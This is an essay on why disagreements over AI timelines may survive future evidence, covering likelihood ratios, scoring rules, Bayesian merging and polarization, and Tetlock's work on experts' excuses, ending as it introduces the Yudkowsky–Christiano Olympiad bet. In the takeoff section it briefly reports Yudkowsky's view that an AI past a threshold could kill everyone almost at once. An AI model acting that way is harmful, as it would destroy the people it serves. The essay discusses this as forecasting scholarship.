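# Disagreements about AI timelines that future evidence may not settle

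## What it takes for an outcome to settle a disagreement between forecasters

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability or effect on the world. Forecasters usually express it as probabilities over a range of dates, and informed people's timelines differ widely. Suppose that in 2026, Forecaster A gives a 40% probability to a rapid-progress scenario by the end of 2031, in which AI matches or beats top human experts across most intellectual work. Forecaster B gives the same scenario 5%. They could both live through 2031, read the same news, and still disagree nearly as much as before, without either of them having reasoned badly.

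Part of the explanation is that a probability commits a forecaster to very little. A, at 40%, thinks rapid progress will more likely than not fail to arrive by the date. We can read her 40% as the price at which she would bet, or as a claim that about four in ten of all the events to which she gives 40% should happen. A single event cannot show that she was wrong on either reading. Rapid progress by the date would count more heavily against B, who gives it 5%, but events to which careful people give 5% still happen about one time in twenty.

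The 2016 US presidential election set off a public argument of this kind. Crane and Martin (2017), in *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, describe the two available explanations: either the polls or the models had failed, or the analyses were sound and something improbable had happened. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, thinks one result can discredit an extreme forecast. In *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), he gives the example of models that gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance of winning. He says it is nearly impossible to use results to choose among the reasonable forecasts that remain.

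Someone also has to rule on what happened. Forecasters call this ruling the resolution of a question, and well-run tournaments and forecasting sites publish the criteria for it before anyone makes a forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under the authors' direction, discusses forecasting sites' questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI at human level across most intellectual work). These questions need a checkable target, which is therefore narrower than what most people mean by AGI. Narrow targets are easier to meet, and Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues suspect that this makes the sites' dates earlier than those of expert surveys.

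Suppose forecasters A and B agree on criteria for classifying AI progress by 2031 as little, modest, or rapid (the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has made forecasts for a similar set of outcomes in 2030). Both think modest progress is fairly likely.

| Outcome by the end of 2031 | A's probability | B's probability | Likelihood ratio, A to B | Observer's odds afterwards, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
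| Little progress | 15% | 35% | 0.43 | 30:70 |
| Modest progress | 45% | 60% | 0.75 | 43:57 |
| Rapid progress | 40% | 5% | 8 | 89:11 |

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation on one view divided by its probability on a rival view. An observer who starts with even odds on whose forecast was better multiplies those odds by the ratio. Rapid progress would move her to 8:1 for A, which is a substantial shift but still leaves a one in nine chance that B's forecast was better. Little progress would move her to about 2.3:1 for B. Modest progress has a ratio of 0.45/0.60, or 0.75, so it would move her only from 50:50 to about 43:57. A and B both consider modest progress the most probable outcome, so on either view the observer will most likely learn very little after five years about whose forecast was better.

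A similarly lopsided real question comes from a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its 169 participants included specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy in earlier tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Specialists gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If Bostrom says yes, the result will favor the specialists 9:1. If he does not, which both groups thought far more likely, it will favor the superforecasters only 99:91, or about 1.09:1.

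Sarma and colleagues sort opinion into three camps by how people think technology develops. "Scaling maximalists" expect larger versions of current systems to reach AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think the field needs further ideas first, and their dates run from the 2030s past the 2050s. "Economic skeptics" may accept early dates for the technology but expect firms, regulators and workers to absorb it slowly. Forecasts also vary by source. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. In early 2026, the crowd forecast on the site Metaculus was about 2033, on an easier definition. Superforecasters have tended to expect less of AI than specialists do, while company heads such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei have named 2026 or 2027. Among independent analysts, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario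 *AI 2027*, has a median of 2030 for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. The philosopher Toby Ord, who cites both forecasts in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, has a median of 2038 for AI that transforms the world.

The table is harder to apply because these forecasters are not all predicting the same thing. The RAND report distinguishes between the date when a capability first exists, the date when people widely use it, and the date when it measurably changes the economy. Computer scientists mostly forecast the first, and economists the third. Suppose that at the end of 2031 AI systems beat specialists on nearly every test of intellectual work, but employment and productivity look much as they did in 2026. A cites the tests, calls the outcome rapid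 progress and claims 8:1 in her favour, while B cites the economic figures, calls it little progress and claims about 2.3:1 in his. Both calculate correctly, but they use different rows of the table. An observer who cannot choose between the labels, and who finds the facts equally probable under either, can only compare the combined 55% that A gave to those two rows with B's 40%. That favours A by less than 1.4:1, rather than the 8:1 that had seemed possible.

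### How many questions it would take

Several questions together may separate A and B even if one cannot. An observer with several independent results can multiply their likelihood ratios or, more easily, add the logarithms. The logarithmic score is therefore the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. The best possible score is 0. If progress is rapid, A scores ln 0.40, or −0.92, and B scores ln 0.05, or −3.00. The gap of 2.08 is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio, 8. If B had said 0%, his score would be minus infinity, which MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares to a gambler staking all his money on the wrong result. Statisticians call the score "proper" because a forecaster expects to do best by stating what she believes. The score ignores how she divided her probability among the outcomes that did not occur.

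We can use this score to estimate how many questions it takes to tell two forecasters apart. If A's probabilities are right, she leads by 2.08 in 40% of cases, trails by 0.29 in 45% and trails by 0.85 in 15%, for an average lead of about 0.58 a question. If B's probabilities are right, his average lead is about 0.37. Statisticians call this average the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If odds of 20:1 would count as settling the matter, the lead has to reach 3.0, the logarithm of 20. That takes roughly five independent questions if A is right and eight if B is. Those are averages, and the actual number will vary with luck. The forecaster with the right probabilities needs about a dozen questions to have a 95% chance of being ahead at all.

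A dozen questions are enough here only because the gap between 40% and 5% is unusually wide. For events near even odds, MacKay considers a forecaster who is always ten percentage points off, under the Brier score, which penalises the squared distance between forecast and outcome. Against a rival who knows the true probabilities, this forecaster still has a 16% chance of scoring better over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. If the error is halved to five points, it takes 1,600 questions to bring the chance down to 2%, because the penalty for an error grows with its square while the noise grows only in proportion to it. MacKay's department runs a forecasting tournament on World Cup football, which he won in 2010 with an average score 0.002 ahead of the runner-up. By his rule of thumb, he would have needed a margin of about 0.02 to claim that he was the best forecaster rather than a lucky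 one.

An outcome is weaker evidence of who forecasts best when many people have made forecasts. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated contests of 100 questions. Between two contestants, one typically off by ten percentage points and the other by fifteen, the more accurate one scored better 78% of the time. When he entered 300 contestants whose typical errors ran evenly from zero to thirty points, the winner most often came from around the hundredth place in true accuracy. The best forecasters give nearly the same answers and get nearly the same scores, while a few of the many less accurate ones repeatedly err in the lucky direction. So many people have published AI timelines that someone's will fit what has happened by 2031 very well, and that fit alone will be thin evidence that its author understood why.

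When events are rare, as presidential elections are, forecasters take a long time to build a track record. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculate that a forecaster who calls the winner 75% of the time needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone tossing a coin. They also calculate that separating a perfectly calibrated forecaster at 89% from a rival at 85% takes 2,588 years. Gelman objects that they count only wins and losses, while a forecast of the margin provides much more information. Correctly predicting a landslide, for example, is strong evidence that a forecaster isn't just tossing a coin. Similarly, asking how far a measure of AI will have moved by 2031 yields more information than asking whether it will have passed a line. But for comparing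 one serious forecast with another, which is the comparison that matters here, Gelman agrees that the differences in score are too small for the number of events. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that forecast, has the same problem even though its questions are far more frequent. Detecting an edge of 0.003 to 0.008 over the market consensus with 80% reliability takes between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions.

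All these counts assume that the questions are independent, but questions about AI are not. An AI system's score on a mathematics test in 2031, the length of the programming jobs it can finish alone, and its developer's revenue all depend heavily on whether growth in computing power and investment has continued. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which one toss of a fair coin sets the chance of every event in a long list of yes-or-no events at either one quarter or three quarters. Before the toss, the correct probability for each event is one half. But a forecaster who says so will lose either to a rival who said three quarters throughout or to one who said one quarter throughout, depending on the coin. A longer list doesn't fix this, because every event depends on the same toss. If AI results between 2026 and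 2031 depend on continued investment in a similar way, they could make a confident forecaster look better than one with the right amount of doubt.

Grimmer and colleagues put the same point in a formula. Suppose a forecaster calls N contests in each of T elections. The variance of her measured accuracy is

σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T,

where σ² is the variance of a single hit or miss and ρ is the correlation between hits in the same election. Adding contests shrinks the left-hand term and leaves the other one alone. Treat 2031 as a single election and take ρ as 0.2, purely for illustration. Fifty AI questions then carry as much information as 4.6 independent ones, and no number of further questions would lift the total above five. A and B needed about a dozen. *ForecastBench* (2024), another benchmark for AI forecasters, acknowledges that its tests assume independence and may overstate their confidence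 as a result, and takes some reassurance from the variety of subjects its questions cover. A list of questions on AI alone offers less of that reassurance.

The results so far fit the arithmetic. At the latest count, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had outcomes. These covered AI, climate technology, weapons and other subjects, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and specialists. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Accuracy on those questions was also not associated with any particular view of the long-term risks. Forecasters can do the arithmetic in advance. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends that seismologists check, before looking at the observations, whether the amount of data they expect could distinguish two forecasts. A and B could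 do the same in 2026 with the table above.

### How a dispute can outlast its date

Disagreements sometimes survive because a forecaster is stubborn. If B agrees that 2031 brought rapid progress and that he gave it a 5% chance, but forecasts as before, he is refusing to make an update that follows from his own probabilities. (How far two honest people must converge on shared evidence is a separate question, and there are theorems about it.) A and B can also keep disagreeing in six other ways, without either of them refusing to update. Experts on the whole do change their forecasts. Ord notes in Forethought's essay that people with "long" timelines now often mean ten or twenty years, where they once meant thirty or more.

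Modest progress is *weak evidence* because both views gave it nearly the same probability. Kokotajlo's forecast is a current example. His distribution peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that AI will reach the level of top experts by then. If 2028 ends without such AI, the evidence will favour a sceptic who gave that outcome 98% over Kokotajlo, who gave it 73%, by only about 1.3 to 1. The public may judge the forecast more harshly, since Ord remarks that most people take a named year as the point when they may start complaining that the event hasn't happened.

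In a *disputed classification*, the parties accept the same facts but classify them as different outcomes, as A and B did with the test results and the employment figures. Even when they agree on the classification, there can still be a *disputed cause*. Suppose both accept that progress was modest. A blames a shortage of chips that new factories will soon relieve, while B thinks the methods have reached their limits, so they make opposite predictions for 2035. The cause of high scores can be disputed too, since a system may do well on a test because it has learned the subject or because the test questions were in its training data.

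Many forecasts are conditional and apply only if, for example, nobody deliberately slows AI development. If a government or company does so, the *conditions have failed* and the forecast is not scored. Forecasters can disagree about what counts as a failed condition. The RAND report largely assumes that the current course of investment and scaling will persist, and lists things that could end it, including credit tightening, regulation, public backlash and a technical plateau. If A had attached that assumption to her 40% and a plateau occurred, she could say that her forecast never applied, while B would answer that he had been predicting a plateau.

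Sometimes an outcome does little to settle a disagreement because scores on the test are already near the maximum. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the best systems went from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, with human experts at roughly 90%. Near the top of the scale, a forecaster who expects enormous gains in AI capability and one who expects slight gains predict almost the same score, so even an accurate result has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

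The last kind is the *unclear question*, whose wording doesn't specify what would count as the forecast coming true. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives the example of a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet fulfilled this forecast in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands of people, millions or billions. Clearer wording would have prevented this problem. The Bostrom question is clear in this respect, since he will either affirm that AGI exists or not. But a clear ruling that he has not affirmed it would still shift an observer's odds by only 1.09:1.

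## Why shared evidence can leave two reasoners apart

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved an optimistic result about shared evidence. Two people with different opinions who watch the same stream of events will, under one condition, eventually make the same predictions about the rest of it. Statisticians call this the merging of opinions. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, interprets the theorem to mean that all rational people who are "not too opinionated" will agree, given enough common data.

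"Not too opinionated" here means that each person must give positive probability to everything the other gives positive probability to. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* states that, as the two people keep observing, even the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero.

Two forecasters can agree on which finite records are possible and still never converge. Suppose forecaster A is certain that each year has a 10% chance of bringing a major AI breakthrough, independently of other years, and forecaster B is certain that the chance is 5%. Both give positive probability to any record of the next ten or hundred years. But over an endless record, A is certain that one year in ten will bring a breakthrough, and B is certain that one in twenty will, so each gives zero probability to the records the other expects. They will keep predicting 10%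 and 5% forever, whatever happens. If each had spread some probability over every possible rate, both would have converged on the observed one. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, a paper on how rarely beliefs merge, treats such failures as typical and concludes that agreement requires substantive restrictions on people's initial beliefs.

Even where the condition holds, the theorem guarantees agreement only in the long run. It gives no rate of convergence, so it can't be used to predict how close two people's opinions will be by 2031. It also covers only predictions of things that both people will observe. They may come to agree on all of these predictions and still disagree about which theory explains the observations, and opinions about AI timelines usually rest on a theory.

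### Two theories and one modest result

Suppose A and B are now weighing two theories. Under "sudden takeoff after a threshold", AI improves at an ordinary pace until it can do most AI research itself, then improves extremely fast. Under "steady diffusion", it keeps improving and spreading through the economy at roughly the pace people are used to. A gives takeoff a 70% chance and B gives it 10%, and both give the rest to diffusion. They agree that modest progress by 2031 has a 50% chance if takeoff is right and an 80% chance if diffusion is right.

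Progress turns out to be modest. Both reasoners multiply their odds on takeoff by the likelihood ratio, which is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. A's odds fall from 2.33 to 1.46, a probability of about 59%. B's odds fall from 0.111 to 0.069, a probability of about 6.5%.

Both have moved towards diffusion, but their log-odds are as far apart as before. The log-odds of a claim are the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is its probability. A began with log-odds of 0.85 on takeoff and B with −2.20, a gap of about 3.0. Whenever they agree on the likelihood ratio of some evidence, updating on it adds the same number to both, in this case −0.47, so the gap stays the same.

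The gap in percentage points eventually closes, because probabilities cannot go below zero. Nine modest results in a row, if they were independent given either theory, would bring A down to about 3% and B to 0.2%, which most people would call agreement. At five years per result, that would take 45 years.

So far A and B have agreed on what the period before a takeoff would look like. That is a strong assumption, since nobody has seen one. Suppose instead that A thinks a takeoff would come with little warning, so she gives modest progress by 2031 a probability of 0.8 under takeoff. B thinks that AI approaching the threshold would already be transforming research and industry, so he gives modest progress only 0.2 under takeoff. Both still give it 0.8 under diffusion.

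| | A's probability of takeoff | B's probability of takeoff | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2031 | 70% | 10% | 3.0 |
| After modest progress, if both gave it 0.5 under takeoff | 59% | 6.5% | 3.0 |
| After modest progress, if A gave it 0.8 under takeoff and B gave it 0.2 | 70% | 2.7% | 4.4 |

In the last row, A has learned nothing about takeoff, because she thought modest progress equally likely on either theory. B has cut his odds to a quarter of what they were. Both applied Bayes's rule correctly to the same news, and they now disagree more than they did before. But if they keep these conditional probabilities for the following five years, A will give another spell of modest progress 80% and B will give it 78%, a difference of two points, even though they are 67 points apart on the theory.

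### How little uncertainty it takes

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) proved in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that people who differ only slightly about what a hypothesis predicts may not end up agreeing. So a defender of the optimistic view can't assume that A and B would end up together if they differed slightly, rather than wildly, about what takeoff predicts.

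In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, two people see the same endless series of signals and want to know which of several possible states of the world is the actual one. The older convergence results assume that everyone knows how often each signal occurs in each state. Acemoglu and colleagues instead assume that each person is unsure of these frequencies and rules out no possible value, which they call full support. For instance, Person A might be nearly sure that a takeoff would produce encouraging results 75% of the time, but she leaves some probability for 74%, 40%, and every other figure.

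After an endless series of signals, both people know the long-run frequency of encouraging results exactly. Call it ρ. Each person's final odds on takeoff are then

prior odds × f(ρ | takeoff) / f(ρ | diffusion),

where f is that person's own probability density for the frequency under each theory. All the evidence has boiled down to the single number ρ. Since nobody ruled out any frequency, the ratio of densities is neither zero nor infinite, and neither person ever becomes completely certain. Unless their priors and densities happen to balance, they also never completely agree.

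The remaining disagreement can be large enough to matter, as it is in the main example of Acemoglu and colleagues. Suppose A is nearly sure that the signals favour the correct theory extremely close to 75% of the time, and B is nearly sure that the figure is extremely close to 76%. Each also gives a small probability to the signals being worthless. If 75% of the signals favour takeoff in the long run, A sees what she expected to see if takeoff was right, and becomes almost certain of it. B sees a frequency that he thought almost impossible on either theory, so he decides that the signals are worthless and returns to his prior. If the figure were 76%, B would become almost certain and A would return to her prior. Before any signal arrives, each is almost sure that they will learn the truth and the other will not. If their priors were one third and two thirds, their final probabilities would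 differ by about a third or more, whatever the signals were.

The theorem extends this to every model in which people know the signal frequencies. For each such model, Acemoglu and colleagues show how to add an arbitrarily small amount of uncertainty that makes both people practically certain their beliefs will end up substantially apart. If their priors differ, their beliefs end up apart at every possible long-run frequency.

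In one broad class of cases, whether adding a little uncertainty prevents agreement depends on how fast a person's probability falls as a frequency gets further from the one she expects. Agreement survives if the probability falls as steeply as in a normal distribution, but fails if the distribution has a heavy tail, as a Pareto distribution or Student's t does. Heavy tails can arise in ordinary situations, since a normal distribution becomes a t-distribution when its variance is unknown. Agreement therefore fails when a forecaster is unsure how large her own errors are likely to be.

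But the remaining disagreement may be very small. For a Pareto distribution with exponent 2 and equal priors, Acemoglu and colleagues' formula puts two people about one percentage point apart if one expects the signals to be right 75% of the time and the other 70%, and 26 points apart if they expect 90% and 60%. The disturbing result for people with nearly the same expectations depends on the sharp-edged beliefs of the earlier example, in which B jumps from trusting the signals to ignoring them because they came out one point from where he expected.

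Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that people with very little uncertainty will agree closely for a long time before they drift apart. If both people in the earlier example know the frequencies to about three decimal places, their expected disagreement shrinks for roughly the first 30 observations and then grows quickly. AI forecasters will have few independent observations by 2031 and are very uncertain about what would precede a takeoff, so the last row of the table describes them better than the theorem does. The theorem does refute the general claim that enough data would eventually settle a disagreement.

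Under full support, a reasoner can also draw a different conclusion from the same kind of evidence as it accumulates. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a university president who has to approve a promotion and has heard that a journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers there by the candidate would impress her, and five would impress her more, but 2,000 would make her start to doubt what she had heard about the journal. Someone who sees AI systems get near-perfect scores on every new test may likewise begin to doubt the tests, and how soon that happens will depend on how much they trusted the tests at the start.

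### Moving in opposite directions

A and B can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence without either having chosen a conditional probability to suit a conclusion. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that people can agree on every conditional probability and still move in opposite directions on the same evidence. In one example, two spectators, Alice and Bob, glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. They agree about how chess works, and both see that white is winning. Alice thinks that Smith has the white pieces and concludes that he is the stronger player, while Bob thinks that Smith has the black pieces and concludes that Jones is.

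Jern and colleagues work out when this can happen in situations with a hypothesis, some data and one other unknown. The people may start with different beliefs but must agree on how the variables depend on each other. Their beliefs always move in the same direction if the background facts they disagree about affect the data only through the hypothesis, but can move apart if such a fact affects the data by another route, as the colour of Smith's pieces does.

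We can put the disagreement between A and B over takeoff in this form, with the further unknown being whether a takeoff would show early signs. They now agree that modest progress has a probability of 0.1 under takeoff with early signs, 0.9 under takeoff without them, and 0.8 under diffusion. But A puts the chance that a takeoff would show early signs at 12.5%, and B puts it at 87.5%. Averaging over the two possibilities gives modest progress the same probability under takeoff as before, 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, so one modest result again leaves A's probability of takeoff at 70% and B's at 2.7%.

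If the next five years also bring modest progress, A's probability of takeoff rises to 72% and B's falls to 1.9%. The first result had made A about 98% sure that any takeoff would come without early signs, and modest progress is slightly more likely under that kind of takeoff than under diffusion. It had also lowered B's probability that a takeoff would come with early signs from 87.5% to about 44%. But he still considers modest progress less likely under takeoff than under diffusion, so he lowers his probability of takeoff again.

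Psychologists have often treated this pattern as a plain error. In the best-known study, by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979), supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two fictional studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Both groups became more convinced of their original views. Jern and colleagues suggest how this could have been reasonable. Suppose Alice gives an 80% probability to deterrence but thinks that most experts disagree with her, and that experts who are wrong tend to produce studies that favour their own view. She then has grounds to discount the study that contradicts her. With Jern and colleagues' probabilities, the mixed evidence raises her probability from 80% to about 88% and lowers that of Bob, whose assumptions mirror hers, from 20% to about 12%.

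Jern and colleagues claim only that the 1979 results don't rule out that participants reasoned this way. To check that such cases aren't flukes, they also ran two simulations of 20,000 trials for each arrangement of variables that allows divergence. They chose the probabilities at random, mostly extreme in one simulation and evenly spread in the other. Two correct reasoners moved apart in 5% to 12% of trials.

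They then tested 417 people online on an imaginary medical diagnosis. The patient could have one of four diseases, which were divided into two classes, and a chart showed how common each disease was. Participants judged which class the patient's disease belonged to, saw two test results that pointed to different classes, and judged again. In one version, one result indicated a very common disease and the other a very rare one. A good reasoner should dismiss the rare one as a faulty test and become more certain of her first diagnosis. Among participants who also had to say which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more certain, against 22% in a control version that showed only the classes. In another version, where a good reasoner should become less certain, 63% did, against 39% in the control. Without the extra question, the most common response was to become less certain, even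 where the evidence justified more certainty. People's starting beliefs changed their reactions in the direction that Bayes's rule requires, but many of them did not follow the rule. So when two camps of AI forecasters both grow more confident after the same news, they may be reasoning well or badly.

### Which assumption was wrong

A belief about what the early signs of a takeoff would be is what philosophers of science call an auxiliary assumption. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a physicist never tests a hypothesis on its own. To derive a prediction, she also needs assumptions about her instruments, the surrounding conditions and other theories. If the prediction fails, she can deduce that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument in 1951 from physics to knowledge in general.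 He thought that people can keep any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs.

In the early nineteenth century, Uranus was straying from the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory of gravity. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew of all the planets. Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that place. Mercury was also deviating from its calculated path, and in 1859 Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, later called Vulcan, to explain it. Astronomers looked for Vulcan for decades without success, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's path with a new theory of gravity. Nobody could have told from logic alone that an unseen planet would explain Uranus's path but not Mercury's.

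Bayes's rule determines how much an unfavorable result should lower a person's confidence in a theory and in the assumptions used to test it, but the amounts depend on what the person believed beforehand. After the first modest result, B's confidence in the takeoff theory fell from 10% to 2.7%, and he also became less confident in his assumption that a takeoff would show early signs. Someone who had started out more confident in the theory and less confident in the assumption would have revised them by different amounts.

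In 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a test for when it is legitimate to rescue a theory in this way. He thought scientists may protect the core of a theory by changing the assumptions around it, so long as the change predicts something new and some of the new predictions come true. He called a series of such changes progressive, and a series in which each change only accommodates the latest failure degenerating. The proposal of Neptune passes this test easily. The proposal of Vulcan also predicted something new, but nobody ever found the planet.

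Suppose A explains the modest progress of 2031 by a shortage of chips. If she stops there, she has only accommodated the failure. She could add that companies with plenty of chips have progressed much faster than the rest, or that progress will speed up sharply when new factories open in 2033. The claim about companies is more useful because B can check it immediately, while the claim about 2033 gives them a new date to wait for. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos set no time limit, so a scientist with a degenerating theory can always say that it is about to recover. Lakatos accepted that such theories sometimes do recover, and asked only that their supporters keep an honest public record of how the theories have fared. The lack of a time limit is a real weakness for anyone who wants to settle a dispute by a given year.

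### How political experts explained their failed forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied how experts react when their forecasts fail. Starting in the 1980s, he asked specialists in politics and economics for probabilities on questions such as the future of the Soviet Union, then interviewed them again once the outcome was known. He described their reactions in *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (1999) and at greater length in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). By 2003 the project had collected 82,361 forecasts from 284 people, according to Daily Speculations, an investors' website. Most of the forecasts covered the next one, three or five years. Experts who were about 80% confident in a prediction were right only about half the time.

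In part of the project Tetlock also asked the experts how confident they were in their own view of the forces at work, how likely an outcome was if that view was correct, and how likely it was if a rival view was correct. He then used Bayes's rule to calculate how far each expert should move when the outcome arrived. He judged each expert by that expert's own conditional probabilities, so the experts did not have the excuse that A and B had. They still moved too little. When events went against them, the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many different ideas, made 59% of the change that their own numbers required. The hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea, made 19%.

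The experts gave reasons for not changing their minds, which Tetlock calls belief-system defences. Some said the conditions of their forecast had not been met. For example, an expert might have predicted the effects of a policy that the government never properly carried out. Others said an outside shock had upset a sound prediction. Some said they had been almost right. A forecaster who had expected Canada to break up could point to the 1995 referendum, which Quebec's separatists lost by about one percentage point. Others said they were wrong only about the timing and the event would still happen. Some said they had made the right mistake, because it was better to overestimate a danger than to miss it, and others said something improbable had simply happened. Still others decided that politics is too unpredictable for anyone's forecasts to count for much.

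Tetlock counted how many experts offered each defence of this kind and also measured how strongly experts agreed with it. Those whose forecasts had failed agreed more than those whose forecasts had come true. Experts often claimed a near miss for themselves, but Collins, in the book review *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, notes that almost nobody did so on behalf of someone else who had predicted an event that did not happen. Tetlock made the same point in the subtitle of a 1998 paper, "I was not almost wrong but I was almost right". If the closeness of Quebec's vote excuses the people who expected Canada to split, it should also count against those who were sure it would hold together. Collins adds that forecasters who had begun with a high opinion of their own ability ended up sounding like radical sceptics about forecasting.

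Any of these defences can be correct in a particular case. The vote in Quebec was close, governments do abandon policies, and improbable things do happen. Tetlock adjusted his scoring to give the experts credit for their excuses, but Collins reports that none of the adjustments brought the hedgehogs level with the foxes. So the excuses don't explain why hedgehogs did worse as a group, though a given hedgehog's excuse may still have been true. *Long range subjective probability*, a later paper on the same project, says that reviewers keen to expose false expertise often exaggerated how badly the experts had done.

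### Giving the excuse a probability beforehand

One useful way to test an excuse is to check whether the forecaster gave it a probability before she needed it. Suppose A gives takeoff a probability of 70%. She thinks that under takeoff, modest progress by 2031 has a 90% chance if there is a severe chip shortage and a 20% chance if there isn't. Under diffusion, it has an 80% chance either way. Progress turns out to be modest, and A blames a shortage that nobody can confirm or rule out. If she had given a shortage a 10% chance in 2026, modest progress had a 27% chance under takeoff, and her probability of takeoff should fall to 44%. If she had given a shortage a 50% chance, her probability of takeoff should fall only to 62%. If she didn't consider a shortage in 2026 and now treats it as certain, her probability of takeoff will rise to 72%, and she will have counted a failed prediction as support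 for her theory.

But if manufacturers' delivery figures confirm the shortage, and it was equally likely on either theory, then 72% is the correct answer for A even if she had thought a shortage very unlikely. B should accept the excuse too and move from 10% to about 11%. A's poor forecast of the chip supply still counts against her, but on a separate question. If she gave the shortage a 10% chance, her logarithmic score is −2.30, compared with −0.92 for a rival who gave it 40%.

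Even excuses that anyone can verify need a probability stated in advance, because something is very likely to go wrong over five years. If there are twenty possible disruptions, such as a shortage, a recession or a new regulation, each with an independent 10% chance of happening and each enough to delay a takeoff, the chance that at least one happens is 88%. If A is free to cite whichever one did, modest progress has a probability of about 0.81 under her theory, almost exactly the same as under B's. To make her takeoff theory distinguishable from diffusion, A must say in 2026 which disruptions she will accept as excuses and how likely each one is.

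Forecasters may have little wish to be precise, because a vague forecast is easier to defend and they have reputations to protect. *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) analyses how such incentive problems affect the testing of forecasts. Without these problems, a test can reject a mistaken opinion even when the data would not bring Bayesian reasoners to agree, but with them, a test can do so only when the data would bring those reasoners to agree.

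## The Yudkowsky–Christiano bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, have both worked for years on the dangers of advanced AI. In early 2022 Christiano published the probability each of them gave to an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The question had a checkable answer, and Christiano wrote down in advance what he would conclude from it.

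### Abrupt or continuous

The bet grew out of an argument about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the argument to a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to arrive gradually, as the Industrial Revolution did. Christiano also argued for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He wrote that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already be transforming the world. He made this measurable by predicting that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

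Yudkowsky went through the essay line by line in September 2021, and MIRI (2021) published the transcript that November. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he accepts that a slightly worse AI will come first but denies that it must have nearly as much effect. He gives two examples. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but the prototypes were not slower aeroplanes. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but they have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Yudkowsky expects world output to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI crosses some threshold and kills everyone almost at once. Christiano replies to the chimpanzee example that evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers are, and he thinks that whatever people deliberately optimise tends to improve smoothly.

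Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find anything to bet on, because the next few years could look ordinary on both of their theories. Yudkowsky named three things he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: a four-year doubling of the world economy, good programmers earning $10 million a year, and $10 trillion spent on training one AI model. Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much either, and he thought the $10 trillion would be spent only after the dangerous period had passed. He offered a 25% chance of economic growth above 10% for four consecutive years before 2045, but pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win this bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end. They also disagreed about the past. In another transcript, "Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky", Christiano complains that Yudkowsky overestimates the size of the jump made by AlphaGo,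 the program that beat a leading Go professional in 2016.

Yudkowsky also makes few confident predictions about the near future, because he thinks it is hard to predict. He said he would struggle to find any event in the next five years that he considered 75% likely and Christiano 25% likely. They looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely and Christiano didn't, but found no clear disagreement that would resolve in time.

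### The terms

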